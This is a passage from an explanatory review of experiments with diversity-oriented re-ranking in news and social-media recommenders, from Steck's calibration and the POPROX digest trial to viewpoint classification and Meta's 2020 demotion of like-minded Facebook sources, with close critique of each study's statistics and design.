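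The loss of accuracy depends on how much weight, λ, the layer gives to matching the target mix. In Steck's tests on film ratings, λ = 0.5 cut the average divergence of ten-film lists from 0.677 to 0.274, while the share of hidden favourites that appeared in the lists fell only from 20.9% to 19.9%. At λ = 0.99, the divergence dropped to 0.054, but the lists included just 9% of the favourites.

### Where the target comes from

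Calibrating recommendations to a person's history reproduces the variety of their past choices. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that it can even reduce variety when those choices all concern one subject.

The problem would be worse for viewpoints. If 95% of the articles a reader has opened come from their own side of a debate, an even list has a divergence of 0.49 from that history. With Steck's small adjustment, which keeps the logarithm finite, a list with no opposing articles has a divergence of only 0.18, so the layer would rank the one-sided list above the even one.

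A layer meant to broaden what people see therefore needs a target broader than the reader's own history. Steck suggests blending the reader's history with a broader mix, such as the average across all users or an equal share for every category. In the example above, the even list scores better than the 90/10 list once the target share for sport falls below about 73%.

Another option is to predict what people want at a given moment. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer on Spotify's home page that sets the mix of music and podcasts using signals such as the time of day and the user's device. The layer usually picks the mix most likely to get the user to play something, but 1.5% of the time it tries a different one to keep learning.

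In a live test at Spotify, this layer raised the rate at which podcast displays led to plays by 36.6% compared with calibration to the previous 90 days of listening. The rate for all content rose by 3.93%, and total listening time by 1.28%. So a target based on past behaviour wasn't even the best one for engagement. But Spotify's target moves toward whatever people will play, so it broadens the page only when that gets more plays. The test also covered types of content, not viewpoints.

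### A daily digest with more world news

The target mix for a news digest can come from the publisher. Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, using POPROX, a research platform that emails people a personalized daily newsletter of Associated Press (AP) articles. Its subscribers have already agreed to be research subjects (*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, 2025), so researchers don't have to recruit anyone.

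The trial ran for five weeks, from May 18 to June 22, 2025, with 120 readers in the United States. The researchers split them at random into three groups of 40, and each group got the top ten articles in its digest in a different way:

- Topic calibration matched the digest to the topics of the reader's past clicks, using 14 topics.
- Dual calibration added a second target, the balance of domestic and world news in what AP published that day.
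- Dual calibration with rewritten previews used the same ranking, but a language model rewrote some headlines and the lines beneath them.

With dual calibration, the program filled each slot with the article that had the highest value of:

0.15 × predicted preference − 0.25 × topic divergence − 0.6 × domestic/world divergence

The formula for topic calibration left out the last term. The researchers chose the weights by trying 60 random combinations on data from before the trial.

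These weights give the domestic/world balance a lot of influence. Suppose AP's output is half domestic and half world news, and a digest already has six domestic articles and three world ones. Adding a domestic article as the tenth gives a divergence of 0.087, while adding a world article gives 0.020. The difference, multiplied by 0.6, is 0.04. If predicted preferences run from 0 to 1 and the two candidates fit the topic target equally well, the domestic article gets the last slot only if the base recommender scores it at least 0.27 higher.

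The target mix of domestic and world news was the same for everyone, so a reader who had clicked only on American news still got world news. This adds geographic variety but not necessarily variety of viewpoint, because a world story and a domestic story can take the same political line. The trial didn't measure whether they did.

### What POPROX readers saw and clicked

Sun and colleagues measured how far the balance of domestic and world news in each reader's digests, and in their clicks, differed from AP's own. They analysed only the 67 readers who clicked on at least one article.

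| | Divergence of digests from AP's balance | Divergence of clicks from AP's balance | Odds of a click, relative to topic calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic calibration | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Dual calibration | 97% lower | 93% lower | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Dual calibration with rewritten previews | 92% lower | 92% lower | 1.03 (not significant) |

The percentages make the change look larger than it was. If AP had published only domestic and world news, in equal amounts, a divergence of 0.06 would mean a 67/33 split, and a value 97% lower would mean about 53/47. On the same assumption, clicks would have shifted from about 71/29 to 56/44.

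The change in exposure was almost guaranteed, because the layer minimized the same quantity that the researchers then measured. The change in clicks is more informative, since readers could have skipped the added articles. It still doesn't show that they developed a taste for world news, because people can click only on what a digest contains. Even if someone chose articles without regard to place, their clicks would have moved closer to AP's balance. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate readers' choices from what the ranking showed them.

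Readers in the topic calibration group also moved toward AP's balance as the weeks passed. Sun and colleagues think people naturally explored both kinds of news as events unfolded. But part of the shift may be arithmetic, because the measure accumulated everything since the start of the trial, and a mix based on fifty articles will usually be closer to the average than one based on five.

The researchers found no evidence that dual calibration reduced clicks. A typical reader in the topic calibration group had about a 4% chance of clicking on any given article, and the differences between groups were well within what chance could produce. But the trial was too small to rule out large effects in either direction. The reported odds ratio of 1.5 and p-value of 0.36 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 3.6, so the data are compatible with anything from a 40% drop in the odds of a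 click to more than a tripling. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it more than tripled those odds or cut them by about 70%. It would not have detected a change as small as the one on NU.nl, which was about three extra clicks per thousand displays.

One difference in behaviour did reach significance. Readers in all groups were more likely to click on topics they had clicked on before, but this tendency was 28% stronger with dual calibration and 21% stronger when the layer also rewrote previews. People seem to have relied more on familiar topics to decide what to open when the selection was broader.

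Evidence on satisfaction is even more limited. Only 28 people answered any of the surveys, and Sun and colleagues treat the answers as descriptive. At the end of the study, agreement that future newsletters should balance domestic and world news was about 33% higher with dual calibration than with topic calibration alone, but only about 8% higher in the group that had the same dual-calibrated ranking with rewritten previews. Each group had at most about nine respondents, so one person's answer could change a group's result by 11 percentage points or more. Sun and colleagues report opinions about balance and control, but no comparison of overall satisfaction.

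### Headlines rewritten for each reader

The rewritten previews were meant to get readers to open the articles that the domestic/world target had added. If an added article was similar enough to something the reader had clicked on before, the language model GPT-4o-mini rewrote the preview to connect the two. For example, a reader who had opened a story about Google's antitrust trouble in Europe might see a headline presenting Google's American trial as a follow-up. If nothing was similar enough, the model worked in one of the reader's favourite topics instead. It presented a story about auroras on Jupiter as one about "technological advancements in space imaging".

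Before the trial, 24 people tested the system in a pilot, and some of the connections it drew between stories were bad. One preview linked the death of Virginia Giuffre, a prominent accuser of Jeffrey Epstein, with a change of leadership at the convenience-store chain 7-Eleven, and presented both as stories of "determination".

The researchers had set the similarity threshold at 0.3, partly on the basis of an automatic score that compares the wording of the old and new previews but doesn't measure whether a comparison is tasteless. The published prompt also requires the model to mention the earlier article explicitly, even when the two stories are unrelated. After reviewing the testers' complaints, the researchers found that a threshold of 0.4 separated the bad examples from the good ones, and they used it in the trial.

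Because the threshold was stricter, only 10% of the 5,362 articles sent to the group with rewritten previews got a preview linked to an earlier story. Another 32% got one based on favourite topics, and 58% kept AP's wording. Overall, the rewriting made no detectable difference to how balanced people's clicks were.

The odds of a click were 42% higher for previews linked to earlier stories than for articles with AP's wording, which would raise a 4% chance of a click to about 5.6%. The result was barely statistically significant, and articles weren't randomly assigned to the two kinds of preview. An article qualified for a linked preview because it resembled something the reader had already opened, so it might have attracted more clicks with AP's wording too. The analysis adjusted for interest in broad topics such as "Business" or "Technology", but someone who has followed one Google case may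 want to read about the next for reasons those topics don't capture.

Previews based on favourite topics had no clear effect on clicks overall, but they strengthened the link between past interests and clicks. This runs against the tool's purpose of leading people beyond their habits.

### Putting environmental news at the top

An experiment in Britain also compared moving articles with rewriting them, and moving them worked better. *Nudges for news recommenders*, published in the *Journal of Communication*, reports the week-long test in a news app, which 502 people completed (Mattis, 2024, data archive). In the autumn of 2023, the researchers filled the app each day with articles from major British outlets and varied the prominence of environmental stories and the complexity of their text.

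*Nudges for news recommenders* (2025) reports that placing environmental articles prominently and highlighting them made people more likely to open them. People also spent longer reading them and remembered more of their content. Automatically simplifying the text had no significant effect. Neither change lowered users' satisfaction.

The recall result is valuable because few tests of recommenders check whether people remember what they read. But the researchers changed position and highlighting together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The effects also seem to have been fairly small. *Nudging News Engagement*, Mattis's dissertation, which includes this experiment and related studies, gives the example of people being 1.5 times as likely to click on a promoted article.

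The target here was an editorial decision to show people more of one topic. That doesn't necessarily make a feed more varied, since a reader who already opens mostly environmental stories would get a narrower one. Still, the result shows that a layer can steer people toward a chosen subject without an obvious loss of satisfaction, though they might react less calmly to prominent articles they disagreed with.

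### Feeds that ignored readers' interests

*More of the Same?* (Kasangu, Starke and Trattner, 2025) tested what happens when most of a feed doesn't match what a person has chosen before. The researchers recruited 200 paid participants through Prolific and asked them to save at least five articles from a general news feed. Two days later, 166 of them returned to a new feed. For 81 people, the target mix was 70% articles like the ones they had saved and 30% unfamiliar ones (the aligned feed). For the other 85, the proportions were reversed (the disaligned feed). Similarity was based on the words in the articles, so the study varied subject matter, not viewpoint.

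The program's labels were rough. It scored each article by combining similarity, weighted 0.6, with a bonus for being recent, weighted 0.4, and labelled the article "familiar" if the score reached 0.5. If the bonus can reach 1, a brand-new article would need a similarity of only 0.17 to qualify. Even so, people said on average that 71% of the articles in the aligned feed were familiar, against 36% in the disaligned feed. But they rated the two feeds as almost equally diverse, much as NU.nl's readers failed to notice extra variety.

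| | Aligned feed | Disaligned feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average clicks, first visit | 5.85 | 5.75 |
| Average clicks, second visit | 5.51 | 4.06 |
| Satisfaction with chosen articles (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 4.34 |

Clicks fell in both groups, but mostly in the disaligned one. Kasangu and colleagues call the difference between the two declines "not significant", but its p-value of 0.045 is just under the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the evidence is borderline at best. The rule about saving five articles probably raised clicks on the first visit. On the second visit alone, the gap of 1.45 clicks falls just short of significance.

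The aligned feed didn't make people more satisfied with the articles they chose. The disaligned feed scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. People who found more of their feed familiar didn't rate its quality any higher either. But the satisfaction questions covered only the articles people had picked, so someone who scrolled past ten dull stories to find two good ones could still give those two the highest rating.

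A study with 81 people in one group and 85 in the other has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, or roughly a third of a point on this satisfaction scale. With 40 people per group, as in the POPROX trial, the difference would have to be about 0.63 standard deviations for the same chance of detection, even if everyone answered the survey. Real effects may well be smaller. Twitter users, for example, rated the algorithm's political picks 0.18 standard deviations lower. To detect a difference of that size between two separate groups, a study would need nearly 500 people in each.

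## Showing news readers opposing opinions

The layers described so far vary recommendations by subject, place or type of content. Showing readers the other side of an argument is harder, because a program first has to identify which articles express opposing opinions. Word frequencies are little help, and few articles are labeled by viewpoint. Researchers have therefore used indirect signs, such as how positive the writing is, where the writer places blame for a problem, or who likes to read the article.

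### Judging viewpoint by tone

Tintarev, Sullivan and colleagues (2018), in *Same, Same, but Different*, measured how far apart two articles on an issue were mostly by their style. They used American articles supplied by Blendle, a Dutch service that collects journalism from many publishers. Differences in tone, meaning how positive or negative the wording was, made up 25% of the distance score, and differences in the author's apparent confidence another 20%. Most of the rest came from how grave or complex the articles were and from a second measure of sentiment. Subject matter counted for only 16%, to keep the layer from selecting articles on other issues.

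The researchers had noticed that articles with a positive tone tended to argue for something, and articles with a negative tone against it. But a columnist can defend a tax cut by furiously attacking its critics, and the program might then group the column with those opposing the cut.

The team used this distance in maximal marginal relevance and tested it on 386 articles about the 2017 tax reform bill. Hand-chosen weights produced a diversity score of 0.41, compared with 0.31 for the best weights from an automatic search. But the score measured how far articles differed in topic and news section, so a list could score well without containing two opposing opinions. The team also reported no score for a list without the layer.

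The researchers asked 15 people to imagine that they had just read an article and wanted more on the same issue. Each person then chose between an article from the ordinary ranking and one from the diversified ranking, and ten chose the ordinary one. This is weak evidence that readers resist diversified rankings, since 15 coin tosses give ten or more heads about 15% of the time. The researchers also didn't ask whether people thought the two articles disagreed.

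### Breaking an argument into four parts

In *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces*, Mulder, Inel and colleagues (2021) tried to capture more of what an article argues by using frames, a concept from communication research. In Robert Entman's definition, a frame defines a problem, names its cause, passes moral judgement and recommends a remedy. For example, an opinion piece might present a second wave of coronavirus as the problem, blame government policy, judge that ministers acted too late, and call for automatic restrictions once infections reach a set level.

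To learn where these parts appear, the researchers asked three experts to mark them in an opinion piece about Dutch farmers' protests. All three used the article's structure as a guide. The problem usually comes first, causes and judgements come in the middle, and remedies come last. The program follows the same rule of thumb, which suits opinion pieces but not interviews.

| Part of the frame | Where the program looks | What it extracts | How it compares two articles | Weight |
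| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Title and first one or two paragraphs | A mix of 1,000 topics, learned from 900,000 Dutch articles | Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Cause | Middle paragraphs | The subject category of each paragraph | Overlap in categories | 0.4 |
| Moral judgement | Middle paragraphs | How positive or negative each paragraph is | Gap in sentiment between paragraphs on similar subjects | 0.1 |
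| Remedy | Last one or two paragraphs | The subject categories of sentences that make suggestions | Overlap in categories | 0.3 to 0.4 |

The program scales each difference to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. It then uses the total as the distance between the two articles in maximal marginal relevance.

Moral judgement, the part of the distance measure most likely to separate praise from criticism, has only a tenth of the weight. The other nine tenths depend on which subjects the articles mention.

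Suppose, with made-up differences, that one columnist wants compulsory masks in shops and another opposes them. They discuss the same things, so they differ by only 0.1 on problem, cause and remedy, but by 0.8 on judgement. The team's weights for coronavirus were 0.1 for problem, 0.4 for cause, 0.1 for judgement and 0.4 for remedy, which gives a distance of 0.17. A third columnist also wants compulsory masks, but writes about football stadiums. This column differs from the first by 0.5 on problem, 0.8 on cause, 0.1 on judgement and 0.7 on remedy, which gives 0.66. The program would rate the columnist who agrees with the first as almost four times as distant as the one who disagrees.

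The researchers searched for the combination of weights that did best on the 2018 study's score, which measures variety of topic and news section. That is probably why the weights came out this way.

There is still a case for the method, which is better suited to finding different angles on an issue than opposite sides. Mulder and colleagues cite communication scholars who think it is a mistake to equate viewpoint diversity with political disagreement. Two people who both oppose a lockdown, one because it ruins small businesses and the other because it harms children, give a reader different ways to see the issue.

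The team tested it on 214 Dutch opinion pieces about Black Lives Matter, coronavirus, the American election and the power of big technology companies. As λ went from 1 (relevance only) to 0 (distance only), the diversity score rose from 0.55 to 0.79 and relevance fell from 0.58 to 0.27. Some of the rise is circular, because the same topic model helped choose and score the articles.

The articles in the lists also came from fewer publishers. At λ = 0, the most frequently chosen article appeared two to four times as often as at λ = 1, so the researchers suspect that the layer kept picking the same few outliers.

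### The test on Blendle

In 2020 the team tested the layer on Blendle itself, with 2,076 users who often clicked on recommendations. *Multiperspectivity in online news* (Mulder, 2020), the thesis behind the paper, describes two groups of 1,038. Six days a week for two weeks, the researchers picked two articles a day and placed three recommendations on the same issue beneath each. One group got the most relevant recommendations, while the other, with λ at 0, got the most distant ones.

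| | Relevance only | Maximum distance | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks per recommended article | 11% | 8.7% | No |
| Clicks per set of three | 31% | 25% | Yes |

Mulder and colleagues describe the two groups' reading behaviour as largely comparable, and contrast this with the reluctance of the 15 people in the earlier study. But both click measures fell by about a fifth, a larger relative drop than interleaving caused on NU.nl. This setting ignored relevance entirely among articles on the issue, so one that gave relevance some weight might have lost fewer clicks.

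People who did open a diverse recommendation were about as likely to finish it and mark it as a favourite as people in the other group. The researchers didn't survey anyone, so these are the study's closest measures of satisfaction.

Presentation seemed to matter more for the diverse recommendations. Diverse articles with a thumbnail image got 3.1% more clicks, and those with more hearts also tended to get more clicks (a correlation of 0.57). Neither pattern was statistically significant in the relevance-only group. Titles rewritten by Blendle's editors made no detectable difference in either group. The researchers didn't assign images or hearts at random, and an article may collect hearts because it is good, so adding images to unpopular articles might not get them more clicks.

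Coronavirus dominated the news, so 18 of the 24 articles were about it and none were about Black Lives Matter. The result comes mostly from articles on one unusual issue, and from people who already liked following recommendations.

### Labelling articles by their readers

In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022) describe a Swiss experiment that used no text analysis. They built a phone app with articles from six Swiss outlets across the political spectrum and hid which outlet each article came from. Participants first answered more than 20 policy questions, which placed them on a left–right scale and a conservative–liberal scale.

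An article's position was the average position of the people who spent more than ten seconds on it. A reader who liked the article for its politics counted three times, and one who disliked it for its politics didn't count at all. The researchers checked 100 articles by hand and found that the labels largely made sense. For example, articles labeled left-liberal criticized Donald Trump, and those labeled right-conservative criticized immigration. But the method measures the politics of an article's readers rather than of its argument, and a large group of people has to read all the articles before they can be labeled.

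That group was the control group, which saw the newest articles first. A "narrow" group got articles that matched their own position, and a "diverse" group got articles from across the spectrum, with more from the centre. Even the diverse feed favoured the reader's own side. On the left–right scale, the target for someone on the far left had 13 places for articles left of centre, four for the centre and five for the right. The program then combined this target with a similar one on the other scale.

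After five weeks, people in the diverse group had read articles further from their own views (an average distance of 0.43) than people in the control group (0.35) or the narrow group (0.21). The layer therefore changed what people read as well as what they were shown. However, people didn't notice the difference, and all three groups gave similar answers about how many political opinions the app covered. The groups also found the news about equally useful and used the app about equally.

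The finding on usage is weaker than it looks because the researchers recruited 265 people but analysed only 151, nearly all of whom had used the app for at least three hours. Based on the planned proportions, about 53 people started in each of the two smaller groups, but the analysis included only 35 from the narrow group and 28 from the diverse one. Chance could explain the difference between those two numbers, but the analysis would also have left out anyone who gave up on the app because of its opposing views.

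### Did tolerance rise?

Heitz and colleagues measured tolerance by asking participants, at the end of the study, to rate from 1 to 5 how far they could relate to political opinions different from their own. They report higher tolerance in the diverse group than in the control group, especially among conservatives, and conclude that diverse recommendations may reduce polarization.

Their regression gives a less comforting picture. It puts political position on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 1 (liberal) and estimates the effect of the diverse feed as

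1.443 − 2.567 × position

The estimated change is a gain of 1.4 points for the most conservative reader, a gain of about 0.16 for a reader in the middle, and a loss of 1.1 for the most liberal reader. The paper describes a smaller increase among liberals, but the estimate turns negative slightly to the liberal side of the midpoint.

The diverse group had only 28 people, so the two ends of that line depend on very few readers, and neither the large gain nor the large loss is reliable. The measure was also a single question, asked once. The feed may have affected conservatives and liberals differently, but the study doesn't show that it made people more tolerant in general.

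### Small parties in a German election

The same research group ran a second experiment during a state election in Lower Saxony (Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, 2023, *When Recommender Systems Select Political News*). They gave 65 people the news as published and 78 people a feed that favoured articles about small parties. People with the adjusted feed read more about several of those parties, and the two groups differed in what they knew about two of them. Their party preferences didn't differ. They did differ in votes for the Social Democrats, but the researchers couldn't attribute this to the feed.

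The full paper, *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2023), adds that reading a lot about a party could change the direction of people's attitudes toward its issues. But people choose how much to read, so this link is harder to interpret than the comparison between groups.

This layer varied which political parties were mentioned in the recommended news. Party mentions are a rough measure of viewpoint, since an article that mentions the Greens may support or attack them.

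More recent work has focused on tools. The Zurich researchers maintain Informfully, an app for running such experiments. In *Informfully Recommenders*, Heitz, Li and colleagues (2025) added software that labels articles and re-ranks them toward shares set by an editor. In *D-RDW*, Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025) applied these tools to data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*, again using party mentions to represent viewpoints. Two of the three re-ranking methods they added to standard recommenders matched the party target exactly on a measure of inequality. This shows that a layer can hit such a target, but nobody read the resulting lists, and the paper doesn't report how accurate the recommendations were after re-ranking.

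### When the program gets the side wrong

Language models can now estimate an article's position directly, a task known as stance detection. In *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,000 Korean news articles about 47 issues, such as a ban on dog meat. Two trained people had marked each article as supportive, neutral or opposed.

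A news article's position is difficult to classify because journalists often signal it only through whom they quote or what they leave out. The researchers therefore used two models. A small one labels the headline, opening paragraph, closing paragraph and quotations, and a larger one classifies the whole article with those labels inserted. The best version was right 67.8% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the best model without the labels. With perfect labels for the parts, accuracy reached 83.7%.

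An accuracy of 68% is too low to balance a list reliably. If a layer picks one article labelled supportive and one labelled opposed, and each label has a 68% chance of being right, both are right only about 46% of the time. Many errors involve the neutral category, and these do less harm than mistaking one side for the other. But without the extra labels, the model classified 48 of the 323 supportive articles as opposed, or about one in seven. The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Human coders don't always agree on an article's position, which limits how far any program can improve.

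Lee and colleagues also simulated re-ranking for ten readers. In lists of five articles, a measure of political variety rose from 0.535 to 0.622 with ordinary maximal marginal relevance, which avoids articles with similar text, and to 0.647 when the program also used the predicted stances. Precision, the share of recommended articles that were relevant, was 100% before re-ranking, 97.5% with the ordinary method and 98.3% with stances added. Most of the gain in variety therefore came from avoiding similar text, which can bring in other opinions even without stance predictions, at least when all the candidate articles are closely related to the same issue.

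Frames are no easier to detect. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, used a program that sorts articles into 15 general frames, such as "Economic" or "Morality". It was right 67% of the time on American articles like those it had learned from, but only 53% on Portuguese ones, and did especially badly on morality and fairness. In offline tests, their recommender increased exposure to frames that a reader hadn't clicked on before by up to 50%. Like Mulder's method, it varies the angle of the coverage but not necessarily the opinion, since an economic argument for immigration and one against it have the same frame.

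### Which opinions deserve a place

Even with a perfect classifier, someone still has to decide how much space each opinion gets. Journalists use the term "false balance" for coverage that treats two sides as equals when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one, and a balancing layer could produce it automatically.

Suppose 95 of 100 articles accept that a vaccine is safe and five deny it. A layer that gives each side half of a ten-article list would show all five denials and only five of the other 95. A rule that rewards distance also tends to overrepresent fringe articles, because they are often the least like the rest. The outliers on Blendle show how such a rule can keep choosing the same unusual pieces, though those pieces weren't necessarily fringe views.

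One reply is to give each viewpoint a share of the list proportional to its share of published articles. With the vaccine articles, a proportional list of ten would have at most one denial. The Swiss app did something like this by giving more space to the centre, where most of its articles fell. But proportional shares also keep reasonable opinions rare if they are unpopular, and what publishers print is an imperfect guide to what is true. The other common approach is equal exposure. *Informfully Recommenders* gives the example of an editor who wants two parties to get 50 mentions each, in line with journalistic principles or regulations.

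The choice between them depends partly on what a news service is for. Dattawad and colleagues summarize four models of democracy that researchers use to set such goals. Under a deliberative model, for instance, readers should have access to different viewpoints, while under a critical model, voices that usually get little attention should be favoured, which could justify giving a small group more than its proportional share.

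Another reply is to balance only questions of value or policy. In a dispute over whether to ban dog meat, for example, both sides can have the facts right, and showing both doesn't mislead anyone. A layer can also draw only on edited sources, as the Blendle and Swiss experiments did, which keeps the worst material out of the candidate list. These limits help, but many disputes mix facts and values, and a stance label doesn't separate them. The Swiss study leaves the choice of the best mix to ethical debate, and Li and colleagues stress that their target is one of many possible choices.

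### Readers who pass over the other side

The people with the most one-sided news diets may be the hardest to reach. *Challenges for Diversity-Focussed News Recommender Systems* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a survey by Pascal Schneiders and Andreas Riedl about several kinds of recommender. Recommenders designed for diversity were among the most popular overall, but people whose news was least varied were the least interested in them. These readers may find the idea patronizing.

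One response is to adjust the amount of diversity to a reader's existing biases on each topic. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (2025) does this, much as Reuver and colleagues proposed. Another is to give readers more control, as the 2018 system did by letting them set λ themselves. This makes a diversity layer less paternalistic, though someone who wants only one side could use the control to get it.

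However, people who read one-sided news aren't always strongly committed to it. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, ran a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 Facebook users in the United States and found that people were fairly passive about which news pages they followed. If many readers read whatever they are shown, a diversity layer could change what they read without persuading them first. The Swiss results fit this idea, since people in the diverse group read articles further from their own views and apparently didn't notice.

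Neither live test of viewpoint re-ranking provides much evidence about the most reluctant readers. Blendle's participants had all clicked on at least four recommendations in the previous two weeks, and the Swiss analysis left out most of the people who hardly used the app.

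## Facebook's demotion of like-minded sources in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and staff at Meta, Facebook's parent company, tested a layer meant to balance the political content in users' feeds. For three months, it demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, on a site where politics is a small part of what people see. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 23,377 users. The experiment is the largest test of reducing like-minded political sources in a live feed. Users whose feeds were changed saw much less from these sources and spent about as long on Facebook as the control group, and their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

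### Judging posts by their source

The layer classified sources by their audience's politics, not by the content of their posts. It used an internal Facebook classifier that scores each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). A page's score is the average for the people who follow it or share its content, and groups get a similar average. Participants above 0.5 counted as conservative and everyone else as liberal. Friends, pages and groups counted as liberal at 0.4 or below, conservative at 0.6 or above, and neither in between. A source on the participant's own side was "like-minded" and one on the other side was "cross-cutting".

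These cut-offs are crude for people near the middle. Someone who scores 0.51 counts as conservative, so a friend at 0.95 is like-minded and a friend at 0.39 is cross-cutting, even though the second friend is much closer to them. (The results were consistent when the researchers left out participants between 0.4 and 0.6.)

Like the labels in the Swiss news app, a page's score describes its audience rather than the views in its posts. The experiment demoted all posts from like-minded sources, so a friend's holiday photos moved down the feed along with their opinions on immigration. Nyhan and colleagues intended this, because nonpolitical posts can still signal which side someone is on, and because demoting only political posts would have left some feeds almost unchanged. For the median Facebook user, political posts made up 6.9% of what they saw. The experiment therefore varied exposure to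 sources by their political leaning, and the researchers didn't measure the slant of the posts themselves.

The layer worked on top of Facebook's normal ranking and demoted all content from like-minded sources for a random half of the participants. The control group kept the usual feed. The team used the strongest demotion that, according to a pre-test, wouldn't leave anyone's feed nearly empty. The demotion ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, and participants didn't know which group they were in.

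### What filled the space

The table's first two columns show the average share of posts from each kind of source. The last column gives the estimated change in posts seen per day, calculated by multiplying these shares by the daily totals.

| | Control group | Demotion group | Change in posts per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% | −51 |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% | +16 |
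| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% | +23 |
| All posts seen per day | 267 | 255 | −12 |

The demotion cut like-minded sources' share of the feed by 17.5 percentage points. Cross-cutting sources gained only 7.2 of those points, and sources without a clear leaning gained the other 10.3. Facebook feeds at the time came mostly from accounts that people had chosen to follow, and few of those accounts had opposing political leanings.

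Most of the 16 extra cross-cutting posts probably weren't about politics either. If 6.9% of them were, participants saw about one more political post a day from a source on the other side. Even if the true share was twice as high, they saw only about two more.

Although the researchers hadn't designed it to, the demotion also slightly reduced uncivil posts, from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, and posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation, from 0.76% to 0.55%.

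*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes two other experiments in the same project, which changed the balance of sources much less than the demotion did. A chronological feed reduced the like-minded share to 48.1% and the cross-cutting share from 20.7% to 18.7%. Removing reshared posts also lowered both shares, so of the three changes, only the demotion showed people more from cross-cutting sources.

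### Fewer interactions at a higher rate

Nyhan and colleagues measured engagement in two ways. Total engagement is the number of times people interacted with posts of a given kind. The engagement rate is the chance that they interacted with such a post after seeing it. The table shows the demotion's effect on each, in standard deviations.

| | Total engagement | Engagement rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
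| Like-minded: clicks, reactions and likes | −0.24 | +0.04 |
| Like-minded: comments and reshares | −0.12 | +0.13 |
| Cross-cutting: clicks, reactions and likes | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Cross-cutting: comments and reshares | +0.04 | −0.02 |

The two measures moved in opposite directions in every row. This is possible because the total is the rate multiplied by the number of posts seen. Suppose, with made-up rates, that someone in the control group reacts to 10% of the 143 like-minded posts they see each day, or about 14. In the demotion group they would see 92, so even if their rate rose to 12%, they would react to only about 11. Their rate would have to rise to 15.5% to match the control group's total.

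An operator can't tell from the rates alone whether the layer made people keener on their own side and less interested in the other. Nyhan and colleagues read the result in roughly that way, as a sign that changes to an algorithm can't fully counteract people's tendency to engage with congenial content. But the rates could also have changed without any change in taste. The like-minded posts that stayed visible despite the demotion may have been the ones that Facebook's ranking had scored highest, such as posts from close friends, while the additional cross-cutting posts may have come from further down. The average like-minded post would then be more appealing than before, and the average cross-cutting post less so.

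Time spent may be the more useful figure for a platform worried about losing its audience. It fell by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.004, so any loss was small. The main results don't include people's satisfaction with their feeds, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether they found the new mix better or worse.

### Eight attitudes that didn't move

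After the election, while the demotion was still running, the researchers surveyed participants on eight main outcomes, all specified in advance. Two were affective polarization and how extreme people's ideology was. Three measured how consistently people took their own side on issues, on social and political groups, and on candidates. The last three were partisan beliefs about election misconduct, views of the electoral system, and respect for election norms.

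Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The paper's equivalence bounds for these seven, which work much like confidence intervals, rule out effects larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. If the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties had a standard deviation of 40 degrees, for example, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be 4 degrees.

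The estimate for votes and views of candidates was less precise, at 0.056, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111. A positive number means that people sided more consistently with their own camp, so any effect of the demotion on this outcome was probably the opposite of what its supporters would want. The result wasn't significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. None of the 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds, was significant after the same kind of adjustment.

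### Why attitudes might have stayed the same

The most convincing explanation is that the change was small. People lost a third of the like-minded posts in their feeds, but few of those posts were about politics, and Facebook is only one of many places where people hear about it. Someone who sees one or two more political posts a day from the other side, but has the same friends and watches the same television, has little new reason to think differently.

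Nyhan and colleagues also point out that persuasion is difficult, that its effects often fade, and that people may be especially hard to persuade during a bitter election. This can't be the whole explanation, because later re-ranking experiments found small changes in attitudes, one after only ten days and another during the 2024 election, as Stray and colleagues report. Those experiments chose posts by their content rather than by the politics of whoever shared them.

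Three months may also be too short to undo years of using Facebook. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, compare such experiments to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. If past use of Facebook were hiding an effect, newer users might react more strongly to the demotion. Nyhan and colleagues found no evidence that the effect depended on how long someone had been a member. This is only weak evidence against a hidden effect, because recent members had formed their political attitudes elsewhere.

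Showing people more content from like-minded sources might polarize them, even if showing them less doesn't reduce polarization. The researchers chose not to test this because they thought it would be unethical to increase exposure that might polarize people.

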